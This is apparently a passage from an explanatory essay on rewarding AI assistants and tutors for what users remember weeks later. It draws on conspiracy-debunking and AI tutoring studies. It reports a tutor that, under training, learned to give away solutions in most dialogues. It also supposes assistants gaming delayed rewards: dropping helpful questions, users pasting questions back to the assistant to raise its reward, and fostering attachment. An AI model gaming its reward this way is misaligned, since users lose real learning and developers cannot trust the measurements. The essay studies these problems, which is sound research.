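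An exploratory analysis suggests that guiding questions from the chatbot might help. When it asked them, people tended to be slightly worse at spotting fakes during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better afterwards (0.29). The first correlation wasn't statistically significant and the second only just was, in an analysis covering 21 conversational strategies, so the pattern could easily be chance. If it is real, rewarding immediate accuracy would train an assistant to stop asking the questions that help people later.

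### When a belief outlasts its reasons

The original conspiracy experiments seem to point the other way, because the change in belief lasted. Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and two months. At two months, average belief in the theory they discussed differed by only 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their starting belief.

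These figures come from the original paper, which the researchers have since corrected. As Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, they found they had applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. Their data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), has included corrected files since September 2026. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

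The two studies are compatible because the conspiracy follow-up gave people the same sentence they had discussed with the AI, whereas the news study gave them items they had never seen. In Trattner's terms, someone can store the answer "that theory is probably false" without learning a rule for judging the next one.

A second attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, two months after the debunking experiment on the first 2024 attempt, provided a rough test of transfer. New Atlas reports that people who had talked to the chatbot about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would be hidden from the public. A similar follow-up after the killing of Charlie Kirk was less conclusive. Something carried over in the first case, but it may have been a general trust in investigators, since a belief rating can't show which argument a person still remembers.

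People have little need to remember the evidence once they've drawn a conclusion. Someone can avoid a restaurant for years after forgetting which dish made them ill. This is often sensible, and the conspiracy believers may be no worse off for forgetting the temperature at which steel weakens.

The cost appears when the evidence turns out to be wrong. In the earlier worked example, argument 1 cut a user's confidence that bicycle lanes hurt shops from 80% to 61%. Suppose a survey then makes the user 95% sure that most customers drive. With the same conditional probabilities as before, their confidence should rise to

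0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.53 ≈ 0.89

A user who has kept only the conclusion may see no connection between the survey and their view, and stay at 61%. A developer who measured only whether the change lasted would count this as a success. Asking the user which finding should change their mind would reveal that they hadn't kept the reasons for their view.

### Whether the wait is worth it

An immediate test can measure some of what a delayed test does, provided students take it without the assistant. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students did programming tasks with AI and 26 without. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 0.41 on average and the others 0.53. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less but didn't forget any faster.

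*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared students who used ChatGPT, Google or an electronic textbook. After three weeks, the ChatGPT and Google groups' scores on tasks testing knowledge and understanding had dropped to the textbook group's level. An immediate test alone would have overstated what students had learned from those tools. A developer could run both tests for a while and drop the delayed one if the immediate one predicted its results well.

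Either way, users have to answer without the assistant. *Beyond Access* (2026) found that statistics students with unrestricted AI had the highest average on the last practice exercise, while students with guided AI had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help, though many of the differences were uncertain. Supervision also matters, since *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on mathematical word problems when supervised but appeared to do better when unsupervised. Nobody would supervise Pilar as she answers a survey on her phone, so she could paste the museum question into the assistant, whose answer would then raise the assistant's own reward.

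### Teaching to the later test

Researchers have already trained AI tutors by rewarding them for what students can do afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a small language model tutor a simulated student through mathematics problems. After each dialogue, the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers. Judge models also checked whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful, and a rejection by any of them reduced the reward.

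| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with the heaviest penalty | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, training taught the tutor to hand over the answer, the plainest form of coaching. The experiment made this easy by giving the student the same problem again straight away. A delay and a new problem would make a leaked answer much less useful. But an assistant could still learn to use slogans that users remember, or to repeat its argument whenever the user came back, since spaced reminders are a good way to teach slogans as well as reasons.

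*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) also rewards a tutor for what students learn, but only if everything the tutor states is correct. When the student improves, the score is

gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and one who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 both earn the tutor 0.5, because each closed half of the remaining gap. This scoring would stop an assistant from getting credit for users like Hamid, who could probably have solved the museum problem before the conversation, but it would still reward teaching to a familiar question.

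### Why a delayed reward is hard to train on

The wait is a serious obstacle. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot on hearts for roughly 10,000 steps. If each step had to wait two weeks for its reward, training would take more than 380 years. A developer could train in a few large batches, but the rewards in each batch would apply to a version of the assistant that was weeks out of date. Training on predictions of users' later answers would avoid the wait, but it would have the same weaknesses as training on predicted hearts.

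Many users won't return. In the news study, 27% of recruits dropped out even though they were paid $8 a session and offered a bonus for finishing. Those who do return may not do so on time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students booked a second session for about a week after the first, and 80% came within six to eight days.

The developer also has to decide how to score people who never answer. Leaving them out would reward an assistant for putting off users who were likely to do badly. Counting them as failures, much as Costello and colleagues did in their cautious estimate, would reward an assistant for keeping people attached to it, whether or not they learned anything.

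Three weeks also leave time for other influences. Ruth might talk to a shopkeeper, read about the lane in the local paper, or ask the assistant about it again. Her answer to the museum question would reflect all of this, but the developer would credit it to a single conversation.

To ask again, the developer must also keep a record linking each person to what they said. The archive for the conspiracy experiments leaves out free text, and even without it the data are described as "deidentified, not anonymous", because unusual combinations of answers can still point to someone. A stated reason is free text, and Hamid's mentions tiles, garden machinery and customers in vans, which might be enough for a neighbour to recognise his street. He would therefore have to consent to the storage as well as the questions, and people who agree to that may differ from those who don't.

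### A small sample for evaluation

These problems are easier to manage if the developer only wants to know whether an assistant's explanations last. Suppose 60% of users who heard argument 1 can solve the museum problem three weeks later, compared with 45% of a randomly chosen group for whom the assistant left it out. About 170 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% of people reply, the developer needs to invite about 1,130 in total, regardless of how many conversations the assistant has. Other influences on users should affect both groups about equally, so they add noise without favouring either one. With so few people, the developer could also get proper consent and perhaps even supervise them as they answer.

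To check whether the people who reply are unusual, the developer could offer a random subset more money to answer and see whether a higher response rate changes the results.

Training needs far more answers than testing. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors on 500 problems but trained them on 10,000, with eight dialogues for each, so one pass through the training problems took 80,000 scored dialogues. Collecting that many delayed answers at a 30% reply rate would take about 267,000 invitations. Their method also learns by comparing the eight dialogues with each other, which works because the researchers can reset the simulated student every time. A developer can't reset Ruth after she has heard an argument, so they would have to compare her conversation with other people's, and much of the difference in later answers would come from differences between the people.
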